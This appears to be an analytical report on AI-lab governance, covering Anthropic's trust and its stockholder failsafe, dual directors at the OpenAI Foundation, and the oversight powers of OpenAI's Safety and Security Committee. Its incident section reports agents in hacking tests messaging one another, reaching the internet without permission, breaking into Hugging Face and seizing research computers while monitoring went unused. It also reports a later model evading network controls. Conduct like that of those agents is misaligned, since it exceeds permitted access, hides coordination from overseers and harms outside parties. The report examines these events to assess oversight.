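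Anthropic's listing, which cost its trust sole control of a fourth seat, is a recent example of how much can change.

### How stockholders could overrule Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's stockholders are in nearly the opposite position to OpenAI's. They cannot remove a director whom the trust alone elects, except perhaps for cause, but Anthropic designed the trust so that a large enough group of stockholders could change or remove the trust's powers.

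Morley and colleagues describe three ways of amending the arrangement. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the company's directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of stockholders can also amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this last route a "failsafe" that protects stockholders from the trustees.

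At first, the public did not know how large the supermajority had to be. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, published by ailabwatch, revealed the figures from a copy of the charter obtained from the state of Delaware. There were two ways to reach the required vote, and both became harder in November 2025.

| Period | Vote by separate groups | Vote by all voting stock |
|---|---|---|
| Until November 2025 | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% |
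| From November 2025 | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A preferred stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock | 85% |

Series A is the preferred stock that investors received in Anthropic's first large funding round. Meeting the condition in either column was enough, and the trust's own stock did not count in the second column.

The November date came from a formula. The last stage of the trust's growth would begin on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board found that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. A comment under the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the definition. Anthropic raised money so quickly that the last stage began in November 2024, two and a half years early, and the higher thresholds followed a year later. Morley and colleagues say the thresholds rise because the company would have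 more experience of the trust by then, and because a firmer commitment would matter more as its technology became more powerful.

The increase matters among the founders because their holdings are almost equal, according to the figures in Financial Express for September 2026. If their holdings were also almost equal under the old thresholds, four of the seven founders could have supplied a majority of the founders' stock, but six would be needed to supply 75 percent. Two founders who supported the trust could therefore block a vote by separate groups.

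Whether they could block a vote by all voting stock depended on who held that stock. TIME reported in 2024 that Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest investors, owned no voting shares, so neither could take part in a vote to overrule the trust. The required 85 percent therefore had to come from a smaller pool, in which founders, employees and venture investors held a larger share of the votes.

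### The board's part in an amendment

The old charter also required at least 75 percent of the board to approve any change to the provisions on the trust's stock. On a board of seven, that meant six votes. With four directors on the board, the trust could block a change if just two of them refused to approve it.

ailabwatch considered this strong protection against changes to the charter, but pointed out that it might not cover the trust agreement. That is a separate document, which Anthropic had not published. Stockholders who could rewrite the agreement might be able to weaken the trust without touching the charter.

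The safeguard also depends on the trust's directors wanting to use it. When Anthropic prepared its charter for the listing, the board had six members, three of them chosen by the trust. If the 75 percent rule still applied and covered the new condition on the seventh seat, the change needed at least five votes. The other directors could provide only three, so at least two of the trust's directors must have supported it. They may have had good reasons, such as getting better terms elsewhere in the charter, or they may have concluded that the company would be better off if the trust had less power.

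One clause in the old charter appeared to forbid Anthropic from removing the trust's powers as long as the Class T stock existed. ailabwatch noted that this was hard to reconcile with the amendment rules and suspected a misreading. The old charter also promised the trust only five calendar days' notice before a transfer of half or more of the votes, which is hardly enough time to find a new director.

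### Founders and employees after the listing

The old thresholds depended on preferred stockholders' votes. Preferred stock normally turns into common stock when a company goes public, so Anthropic needed a new rule. Mowshowitz wrote in thezvi that, under the structure in the 2026 prospectus, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

The employees' votes presumably come from their Class E stock. Mowshowitz reports that employees receive it almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, and that it expires when the founders' Class F share does.

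This changes who can use the failsafe. Morley and colleagues defended it as a protection for stockholders, and under the old charter a vote by separate groups needed the consent of outside investors. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders and their staff no longer need that consent, so the people best placed to overrule the trust are the managers it helps to oversee and those managers' employees.

Giving employees a part in this has some merit. They know more about Anthropic's models than almost any investor, and many joined because they worry about the dangers of AI. Someone who has pledged shares to charity will not get rich from them, so the system gives the most votes to people who have given up the most money. If the founders turned against the trust for bad reasons, the staff could refuse to help.

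But the staff would be voting on a proposal from their own bosses, probably in the middle of a crisis. Those who had kept some of their shares would also have money at stake. The OpenAI staff who wanted Altman back in 2023 had no formal vote and could only threaten to leave. In a similar dispute at Anthropic, the staff could help the founders overrule the trust by legal means.

Overruling the trust may also require fewer founders than before. If the majority rule that governs the Class F share on ordinary matters also applies here, four founders are enough, whereas the old vote by separate groups probably required six.

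The prospectus also provides for the Class T stock to disappear, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change," KSL reports. If the stock passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. That is a fairly weak safeguard, because they would owe their seats to the new holder.

### Is the trust powerless?

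ailabwatch had raised the possibility that the trust was powerless before seeing the charter. If stockholders could overrule the trustees, and nobody outside knew how many votes it took or who held them, there was no way to tell whether the trust could do anything that stockholders disliked. It had also been slow to start, since the plan was to elect a first director in September 2023, eight months before Kreps joined.

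ailabwatch thought the voting thresholds would be "pretty low" until November 2025, and that their strength after that would depend on who controlled the various kinds of stock. The critic worried more about the unpublished trust agreement, particularly the clause that lets the company and long-standing stockholders enforce it, which they might have used to control the trustees. In a later comment under the LessWrong copy, the critic withdrew most of this objection, after someone independent had explained that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules. The critic eventually concluded, tentatively, that the voting thresholds were reasonable too.

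There is a good case for a failsafe. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and no public electorate can vote them out. If they became corrupt or foolish, they could do great damage through the board of one of the world's most important companies. Morley and colleagues describe the trust as a "modest experiment", and it is prudent to have a way to end it if it goes wrong. The 85 percent threshold is high enough that an ordinary quarrel over a delayed product should not trigger the failsafe.

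The trouble with the failsafe is that stockholders can use it without showing that the trustees did anything wrong. If the trustees break the terms of the trust, the company and long-standing stockholders can already enforce those terms. The failsafe is needed only when the trustees have kept to the terms and a large majority still wants to overrule them. The vote works the same way whether that majority objects because the trustees have shown terrible judgment or because they have done their job at great expense to everyone voting.

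A high voting threshold also offers little protection if the voters all have the same interest. Stockholders who disagree about most things may well unite against a decision that would halve the value of their shares, and Anthropic created the trust for decisions of that kind. If an independent person first had to find serious misconduct or incapacity, stockholders could still remove bad trustees but would find it harder to punish good ones. However, Anthropic would also be stuck with trustees who were honest and competent but badly mistaken, which is presumably why its stockholders wanted a stronger power to remove them.

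## Directors who serve two organisations at once

The OpenAI Foundation's board can dismiss any director of OpenAI Group, but most of the people voting would also be OpenAI Group directors. Anthropic does not have this problem, because none of its trustees sits on its board.

### What Delaware law asks of a dual director

The leading case is *Weinberger v. UOP*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1983. A conglomerate called Signal owned 50.5 percent of UOP, an engineering company, and wanted to buy the rest for $21 a share. Two men who sat on both boards used UOP's internal information to calculate that Signal would earn a return of 15.7 percent at $21 a share and 15.5 percent at $24. The higher price would have paid UOP's other stockholders more than $17 million extra. The two men shared their study with Signal's directors but not with UOP's outside directors, who then approved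 the deal at $21.

The court held that a person with two directorships owes both companies full loyalty, with "no dilution" of either duty. When the same people are on both sides of a deal, they have to show that the process and the price were fair. The judges did not object to the overlap itself, which is lawful and common in corporate groups. They suggested that UOP could have appointed a committee of its outside directors to negotiate with Signal.

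The duty is simpler when a parent is its subsidiary's only shareholder. In *Anadarko Petroleum v. Panhandle Eastern* (1988), the same court held that the directors of such a subsidiary need only run it for the parent's benefit. OpenAI's directors cannot rely on this rule, because Microsoft, other investors and staff own about three quarters of OpenAI Group.

The dual directors are also on both sides when the Foundation and the company negotiate. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the company must give the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if they disagree about how much that is. If the dual directors let the company provide less than it owes, they cannot defend themselves by saying that they were acting for the company at the time.

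### Who sits on both boards

The Foundation had nine directors when the restructuring closed in October 2025. Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long term AGI mission* lists them as Altman, Taylor, Kolter, Nicole Seligman, Larry Summers, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Sue Desmond-Hellmann. All except Kolter also served on the company's board. Summers resigned a few weeks later, so OpenAI's own page then listed eight.

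David Vélez and Robin Vince, the chief executives of the banks Nubank and BNY, joined both boards in July 2026. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) links their appointment to OpenAI's plans to list on the stock market.

| Period | Foundation directors | Also on the company's board | Only on the Foundation's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 9 | 8 (89%) | Kolter |
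| From November 2025 | 8 | 7 (88%) | Kolter |
| From July 2026 | 10 | 9 (90%) | Kolter |
| From September 2026 | 11 | 9 (82%) | Kolter and Christiano |

The nine dual directors are Taylor, Altman, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone, Ogunlesi, Seligman, Vélez and Vince. They make up the company's entire board, and Taylor chairs both boards.

### Did Christiano's appointment meet the condition?

The attorneys general wanted a second director to be serving only on the Foundation's board within a year, but worded the condition differently. The California agreement calls for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides the committee chair. In the looser version reported by Delaware News, the Foundation's board must have at least two directors who do not serve on the company's board.

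Christiano clearly satisfies Delaware's version, but whether he satisfies California's is less clear. "Current" most naturally means someone who was already a director in October 2025, and he was not. OpenAI seems to have read it that way too, since it wrote on its page that a second director will "transition" to serving exclusively on the Foundation's board, which only a dual director could do. On a more generous reading, "current" means anyone who is a director when the year is up, and Christiano qualifies.

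Critics have not pressed the point. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign scorecard from October 2026, treats the condition as a duty to add a director and accepts that the Foundation met it, though "just barely". Its main criticism is that the appointment came late in the year and soon after the Hugging Face break-in made headlines. In its announcement, the OpenAI Foundation described the appointment as building on the commitments to the attorneys general, but did not say that the appointment fulfilled this one.

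The choice made little difference to the balance of votes. If a dual director had left the company's board instead, the Foundation would have had ten directors, eight of them dual. The director's background matters more. A director who had left the company's board would have known it from experience, while Christiano knows far more about safety research than most of his colleagues and has no past votes at the company to defend. Not For Private Gain had asked in November 2025 for a new, independent director with relevant expertise, and he fits that description fairly well. His appointment is probably better than what California asked for, though it may not meet the state's request.

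### What the directors may consider

On most business questions, OpenAI Group's directors balance the interests of stockholders, the interests of people the company affects, and the public benefit, as section 365 of the Delaware Code, *Duties of directors* (2024), requires of directors of any public benefit corporation.

The law gives directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) a lot of room. A director's balancing decision satisfies the duty if it is informed and disinterested, and if a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. In July 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery held in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026) that stockholders challenging the sale of a PBC had not alleged enough to overcome this protection. The court also held that PBC directors who sell control of their company, unlike directors of an ordinary company,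 do not have to pursue the highest price above all else. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, the court suggested that the process used by the board's special committee would also have survived a stricter test.

OpenAI Group's directors could therefore give up some profit for the sake of the mission, even on a purely commercial question. They could also, within reason, compromise the mission somewhat for the sake of profit. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* observes that much depends on how they balance the two.

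OpenAI Group's charter sets a stricter rule for safety and security questions: directors may consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The rule covers the company board's decisions on safety and security, and everything that members of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) decide in that role. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law permits this by letting a company's charter change how its board manages the business.

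This clause protects directors who vote to delay a dangerous model, because they do not have to show that stockholders will eventually gain. It also means that a director who votes for release because quarterly revenue looks weak has broken the charter.

The clause's scope is uncertain. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a safety or security issue. Deciding whether a model is safe to release surely qualifies and setting subscription prices surely does not, but a military contract or a decision to spend less on monitoring could be argued either way. In an earlier statement, the group regretted that the rule does not explicitly extend to lobbying, where the company's commercial interests may also conflict with the mission.

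Directors can also reintroduce financial considerations by appealing to OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director could argue that a delay would harm humanity because OpenAI needs revenue to stay ahead of less careful rivals. The clause does not forbid this argument, which may sometimes be right, but someone who cared only about revenue would make the same argument.

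Dual directors must attend yearly training on what they owe each organisation. Under the California agreement, the training should ensure that "their duties are to the mission, not to private or other interests". That describes their duties at the Foundation, and at the company on safety questions, but not in the company's ordinary business, where the law requires them to weigh stockholders' returns. The course will therefore have to teach them which duties apply to which decisions.

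The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers run the training. Someone who does not work for the company would have been a better choice. Not For Private Gain reports finding no public confirmation that any session had taken place, though it says none was expected. It also asks whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyer.

### One release, two meetings

Suppose OpenAI Group has a profitable new model ready. Some of its testers believe the model could help a fairly unskilled criminal shut down a hospital's computers, while others think the test overestimated the danger. Three more months of testing would probably show which group is right but would cost $2 billion in revenue.

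In the morning, the nine directors meet as the company's board. They first have to decide whether this is a safety question. It clearly is, because the possible danger is the only reason to wait, so they are not allowed to count the $2 billion as a loss to stockholders. One director says waiting would protect nobody because a rival will release a similar model within weeks. Another answers that the rival's directors are probably saying the same thing. They vote six to three to release the model.

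In the afternoon, the same nine meet as Foundation directors, joined by Kolter and Christiano. They now owe their duties to the nonprofit. But that morning the charter already required them to consider only the mission, so they face the same question with the same evidence. The six who favored release have no legal reason to change their minds.

Kolter and Christiano might well vote to wait. When he joined, Christiano wrote that he did not think the AI industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Even if both voted to wait, the Foundation would back the release by six votes to five unless one of the six changed sides.

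If everyone votes the same way at both meetings, the two extra directors can reverse the result only when the company's board splits five to four:

| Company vote (release–wait) | Foundation vote (release–wait) | Foundation's position |
|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 9–2 | Release |
| 8–1 | 8–3 | Release |
| 7–2 | 7–4 | Release |
| 6–3 | 6–5 | Release |
| 5–4 | 5–6 | Wait |

The table assumes that both Foundation-only directors want to wait. More generally, let *c* be the number of dual directors, *k* the number of Foundation-only directors and *r* the number of dual directors who favor release. The Foundation opposes the release if *r* is less than (*c* + *k*)/2. With nine dual directors, the Foundation would need ten Foundation-only directors to overrule a unanimous company board.

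The SSC can halt a release without asking the full board, so these numbers matter most when the committee does not act.

The mission-only clause removes the legal conflict between dual directors' two roles on safety questions. But it also means that the second meeting is unlikely to produce a different answer, because the Foundation gets the opinion of the same people both times.

The two duties conflict more sharply on ordinary business. Suppose the company is considering withdrawing a cheap subscription from poorer countries because it loses money there. As company directors, the nine may give weight to the savings for stockholders. As Foundation directors, they have to ask whether the change serves humanity, and the savings matter only if they help the Foundation pursue its mission. A conscientious director could support the change in one role and regret it in the other. But the Foundation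 cannot veto a decision like this, so its main remedy would be to replace the company's directors.

### Dismissing yourself

Removal power works as a threat only if somebody else holds it, and OpenAI Group's directors mostly hold it over themselves.

When all eleven directors vote, the Foundation's board needs six votes to act. Removing the company's whole board would therefore require at least four dual directors to vote for their own dismissal. People sometimes resign on principle, but it would be unwise for a safety system to depend on four directors doing so together.

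Christiano's seat makes it easier for the Foundation to dismiss some of the company's directors. If the company's board split five to four, the four in the minority could join Kolter and Christiano at the Foundation to dismiss the other five. Before September 2026, the four and Kolter would have had only five of the ten votes, which was not enough. The seat therefore matters more than the small fall in the overlap between the boards suggests.

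The five dismissed directors would lose their seats at the company but keep their seats at the Foundation. They would still have five of the eleven votes when the Foundation chose their replacements, and they would probably resent having been dismissed.

Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement says that even informed and conscientious directors would struggle to keep their two roles apart. It suggests that an important test of the Foundation's board is whether it can recognise and resolve this problem. The Foundation could appoint more directors who serve only on its own board without changing the restructuring agreements, which require at least two and set no maximum. It could also appoint company directors who have no seat on the Foundation's board.

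An exchange in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, gives some evidence about which role comes more naturally to the directors. A lawyer asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. According to Not For Private Gain, he replied that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research staff, so his answer should not be taken as a full account of how OpenAI is governed. Still, it is a strange description from the chair of both boards, because the nonprofit is supposed to supervise the company.

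### What overlap is good for

A Foundation board with no dual directors would know much less about the company. Directors see budgets and product plans and hear managers argue over them, and Delaware law gives them a right to inspect company records. An observer has only the rights an agreement provides. A director who has spent a year approving the company's budgets will also better understand what a delay would cost and whether the managers' excuses are plausible.

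Overlap also makes a deadlock between the two boards unlikely. If the boards had different members, the Foundation could insist on a policy that the company's directors refused to carry out. The Foundation would eventually win because it can replace those directors, but finding replacements might take months, and senior researchers might leave in the meantime. Dual directors can settle the disagreement before the Foundation has to replace anyone.

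These are good reasons for having some dual directors, but not for making every company director one. Two or three could explain the company to the Foundation and tell each board about the other's concerns. Kolter and Christiano already bring back information as observers. Deadlock is expensive when two boards cannot agree on a budget, but when they cannot agree on whether a model is dangerous, a few weeks of delay may serve the public.

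Comparisons with ordinary corporate groups can also mislead, because the OpenAI Foundation is supposed to stop its subsidiary from making money in certain ways. In an ordinary group, the parent company and its subsidiary usually both want to make money, so the same people can run both without much strain.

### Evidence from foundation-owned companies

Foundations own many businesses in northern Europe, including some of Denmark's largest companies. Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, and Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, studied these companies in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013). Earlier research had found, rather surprisingly, that they were about as profitable as companies with ordinary investors. Hansmann and Thomsen wanted to know why some foundation-owned companies did better than others.

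A study of 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 measured the "managerial distance" between each company and its foundation. This is a composite of several features that separate the foundation's leadership from the company's, and it is greater when different people sit on the two boards. Companies at a greater distance from their foundations performed better financially, and the relationship was statistically significant.

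Their explanation is that distance from the company turns a foundation's directors into "virtual owners". Directors who don't help run the company can judge it by its results, much as an investor would, while those who also sit on its board have to judge decisions they helped make.

OpenAI's boards would score badly for separation, but the study does not show that this makes its models more dangerous. Hansmann and Thomsen measured financial performance, not safety or loyalty to a charitable purpose. They also found a correlation, which could arise because successful companies are more likely to set up separate boards. Few of the Danish companies could do much harm outside Denmark.

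The explanation applies to AI developers better than the result does. Dual directors seem to have trouble judging profits objectively, even though profits appear in the accounts every year. They are unlikely to find safety easier to judge, because the evidence is less clear and a mistake may not show up until it is too late. But separating the boards only helps a foundation pursue whatever goal it has. A separate board that cared mainly about the value of the foundation's shares in the company might press it to release models faster.

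Denmark's Committee on Foundation Governance recommends that a foundation's directors should not also sit on the board of a company it controls, except for a wholly owned holding company. The recommendation is not binding, but a foundation that does not follow it has to explain why.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation, one of the country's largest foundations, recently moved in the opposite direction. It controls the drug company Novo Nordisk with about 28 percent of the shares and 77 percent of the votes. In October 2025, the company announced that its chair and six other independent directors would step down after disagreeing with the foundation about how to renew the board. The next month, shareholders elected the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to chair the company. The foundation could force the change because its leaders were not among the directors it wanted to replace, but it gave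 up some of that separation by making its chair the company's chair.

### Serving two competing companies

US antitrust law sets a separate limit on shared directors. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, passed in 1914, prohibits the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations if each is above a certain size. In 2025, that threshold was about $51 million in capital, surplus and undivided profits. The government does not have to prove that the two companies colluded or that anyone suffered harm.

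The act makes exceptions if competing sales are less than 2 percent of at least one company's total sales, or less than 4 percent of each company's. If two companies become competitors after a director has joined both boards, the director has a year to leave one of them. Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, resigned from Apple's board in 2009 as the two companies began to compete in phones and federal regulators started asking questions.

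Section 8 bars anyone from being a director of both OpenAI Group and Anthropic, because the two companies are far above its size limit and sell much the same thing. It allows someone to serve on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, because the Foundation does not compete with the company it controls. A director of an unrelated research institute could also join one developer's board, as long as the institute did not sell competing models.

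The rule would cause more trouble for a safety institute that wanted seats at several developers, because it could not send its best expert to all of them. Sending a different person to each might also break the rule, since federal enforcers argue that one organisation can violate it through separate representatives. They developed that argument mainly against investment firms, and the courts have rarely tested it.

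A director of the OpenAI Foundation who joined Anthropic's board would be a harder case. The Foundation does not sell AI models but controls a company that does, and courts have disagreed about when to treat a subsidiary's business as its parent's. The act mentions only directors and officers of corporations, so its wording probably would not cover a trustee of Anthropic's trust.

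## Safety committees and observer seats

The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) began in 2024 as an advisory group that included OpenAI's chief executive. It can now halt releases, but much of its authority depends on documents that OpenAI has never published.

### From advice to a veto

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee on May 28, 2024, shortly after the company began training a new flagship model. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). The other five members were senior technical employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and alignment science. Six of the nine members therefore worked for OpenAI. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, became the tenth member in June.

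The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board. It made sense to include employees in that review because they knew the models best. Altman's membership was harder to defend, because he would help write the advice, vote on it as a director and carry it out as chief executive.

OpenAI reorganised the committee after the review. *An update on our safety & security practices*, published on September 16, 2024, named Zico Kolter as the new chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. All four were outside directors. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* described Altman's departure from the committee as an attempt to address concerns about conflicts of interest. Managers would now brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. The committee would also have the authority,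 "along with the full board", to delay a release until its concerns were addressed. That phrase left it unclear whether the committee could delay a release by itself.

Before October 2025, the nonprofit's board oversaw all of OpenAI, so it hardly mattered which organisation the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belonged to. That month's restructuring gave the company a separate board. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the SSC belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and its chair may not be a director of the company. The other members may be, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman all are. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, so the committee now has five members if nobody has left.

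OpenAI has not published the committee's voting rules, but committees usually decide by simple majority. On that assumption, Kolter used to need the votes of two of the three dual directors to halt a release, whereas he and Christiano now need only one. The three dual directors can still defeat such a proposal if they vote together.

### How a Foundation committee can bind the company

OpenAI Group is a separate legal entity from the Foundation, so a vote by a Foundation committee does not by itself bind it. The committee's authority over the company comes from three documents.

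| Document | What it provides | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Written consent of the nonprofit's board, September 15, 2024 | Authority to oversee safety and security in developing and deploying models | Only a short passage |
| Contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group | An "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security | No |
| Agreement with California's attorney general, October 2025 | Confirmation that the committee can require safety measures and halt releases | Yes |

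A written consent is a resolution that directors sign instead of voting at a meeting. The California agreement quotes a passage from this consent that covers "model development and deployment", so the committee oversees training and testing as well as releases.

A board that gives powers to a committee can usually take them back, and nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The Foundation has promised California that the SSC will keep its authority to halt releases, and has promised the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's powers. It made no such promise about the committee's members. Six directors could probably remove Christiano from the committee. They would have less choice of chair, because only he and Kolter currently qualify.

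The contract extends the committee's authority from the Foundation to the company. Delaware law on such contracts became clear only recently. In February 2024, a Delaware judge ruled that the investment bank Moelis & Company could not promise its founder a veto over many of the board's decisions, because state law makes directors responsible for running a company. Legislators changed the law that summer to permit such promises to stockholders. The Foundation is a stockholder, so its contract with OpenAI Group should be valid.

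The meaning of "effective approval right" is less clear. According to the California agreement, the right should match the committee's practice before the restructuring, but OpenAI has never described that practice in any detail. An ordinary approval right would oblige the company to wait for the committee to say yes, so a committee still waiting for test results could hold up a release by doing nothing. "Effective" may mean something looser, perhaps that the company can go ahead unless the committee objects. The committee would then have to spot the problem, meet and vote before the launch to stop it.

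The power to halt a release applies even to releases allowed under the risk thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. When a model reaches the "High" level in an area such as hacking, OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also promises safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees, recommends what to do, and the company's leaders accept or reject its recommendation. The SSC oversees the leaders' decisions.

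Suppose a model scores just below "High" in every area, but testers find that it is very good at persuading lonely people to hand over their savings. The framework would let OpenAI release it, because OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category in April 2025, but the committee could still block the release. OpenAI also sets the thresholds, so if the committee could act only when a model crossed one, OpenAI could weaken the committee by raising the thresholds.

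In September 2026, Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had not updated the framework for 17 months, despite promising to review it every year. The framework therefore did not reflect the committee's move to the Foundation or its power to require safety measures. OpenAI had meanwhile published a narrower set of rules, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California and European law. It applies mostly to models that people outside the company can use.

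Outsiders cannot tell which decisions count as "safety and security" under either the contract or OpenAI's charter. For example, Not For Private Gain wants to know whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's February 2026 deal with the Pentagon. California's attorney general should know how the contract treats such cases, since OpenAI agreed to send his office a copy promptly. Publishing the relevant clauses would answer the question for everyone else.

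### Two requests for delay

The best public evidence of how the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony of May 12, 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that besides making the two formal requests for delay, the committee had many times asked for information or more data before its final review, and that these requests had also delayed a model. He said there had been no pushback.

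Requesting data is a good way to slow a release because it doesn't require a vote or an accusation of carelessness, and managers who refuse look as though they have something to hide. If the committee's final review must precede a launch, every unanswered question can delay it. Kolter's account suggests that the committee has had more effect than you would expect from its two formal requests.

Kolter's testimony is much weaker evidence of what would happen in a serious dispute. The committee "requested" these delays and the company agreed, so no one has tested whether the contract would have forced it to. A company would accept a week's delay for another round of tests much more readily than a six-month delay while a competitor launched a similar product. Kolter did not say how long the delays lasted.

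It is also hard to judge whether two objections is a lot. OpenAI released well over a dozen models between the committee's reorganisation and the trial. A strict committee might have objected more often, but a committee that managers took seriously might rarely need to object, because managers would fix problems before the committee saw them. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI denied it. The public doesn't know whether the committee had questioned that release.

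### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face break-in

The committee faced a more serious test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The models were running as agents, programs that carry out long tasks without supervision, and trying to solve a set of hacking problems. Many of them searched for the answers online. The table combines dates from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Not For Private Gain's review.

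| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Began leaving messages for one another, despite being in separate tests | Did not notice |
| Late May | Got onto the internet without permission | One team noticed some of the messages and internet access |
| June 27 | Continued | Responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required" |
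| July 4–8 | Crashed an internal service, then got back online after its repair | Opened a security investigation, repaired the service and resumed the tests |
| July 10–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| July 16 | Continued attacking OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it |
| July 19–21 | Took control of a group of OpenAI's research computers | Investigated an alert, connected it to Hugging Face and told the public |

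Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

According to OpenAI, one team saw the messages on the agents' message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July 5 investigation did not know about the board or understand how important the messages were. Engineers accidentally wiped the board when they rebuilt the crashed service. OpenAI also had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI later calculated that the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

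### The committee's part in the incident

The public record of the SSC's involvement starts on July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed the incident. OpenAI (2026) announced that the committee was overseeing the company's review. Managers were regularly briefing the committee on new controls over the research computers and on how much those controls slowed research. A week later, OpenAI added that it would go through the completed review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

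If nobody had told the committee about the earlier escapes, it lacked the information to do its job. If somebody had, its members either let the tests continue or asked for measures that did not work. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing when, if ever, the committee was told about each escape. It has already published a more embarrassing list of what its agents did.

A veto over releases would not have prevented the break-in, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The important decisions were whether to stop testing in June, whether to restart it in July and whether to run the tests without the usual monitoring. On a broad reading of its powers, the committee could have intervened in all three, because it oversees model development and can require "mitigation measures". Halting a release is only the most extreme of these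 that the California agreement mentions. On a narrow reading, the committee could ask questions about testing but had no veto until somebody proposed a launch.

The narrow reading would leave a large gap. Christiano is most worried about companies using AI to automate their own research, which he thinks could lead to very rapid progress and a permanent loss of human control. He put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, stressing that these were subjective guesses. Much of that research would use models available only to employees. Not For Private Gain also cites a rumor that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique that makes it cheaper and more capable but harder to monitor. A company makes that kind of choice during training, and by the time the committee reviews a finished model, reversing it could mean starting training again.

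### After the break-in

After the break-in, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI restarted that run on August 28. OpenAI has not said whether the SSC demanded the pause or approved the restart. If the committee's approval right covers development, the restart, which came five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, seems like a decision the committee should have made.

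The company also promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. No committee of part-time directors could act nearly that fast. The committee is better placed to check afterwards whether staff followed the rule, and to stop managers from relaxing it when it becomes inconvenient. To do that, it needs the record of alerts, including those staff dismissed.

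OpenAI also planned to revise the Preparedness Framework. When it reorganised the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in 2024, it said the committee would approve its combined safety framework. If that still holds, the committee can refuse the revised framework's thresholds, which would give it a say over many future releases.

*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that another model, a research model in training, got around OpenAI's network controls on September 20 and gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. A few days after the incident, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

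There is no public evidence that Christiano, who had joined the committee earlier that month, was responsible for the decision to hold Astra back. Managers may have decided on their own, or the committee may have told them privately that it would not approve the model. Either would be a good sign, but only the second would show that the Foundation's veto works.

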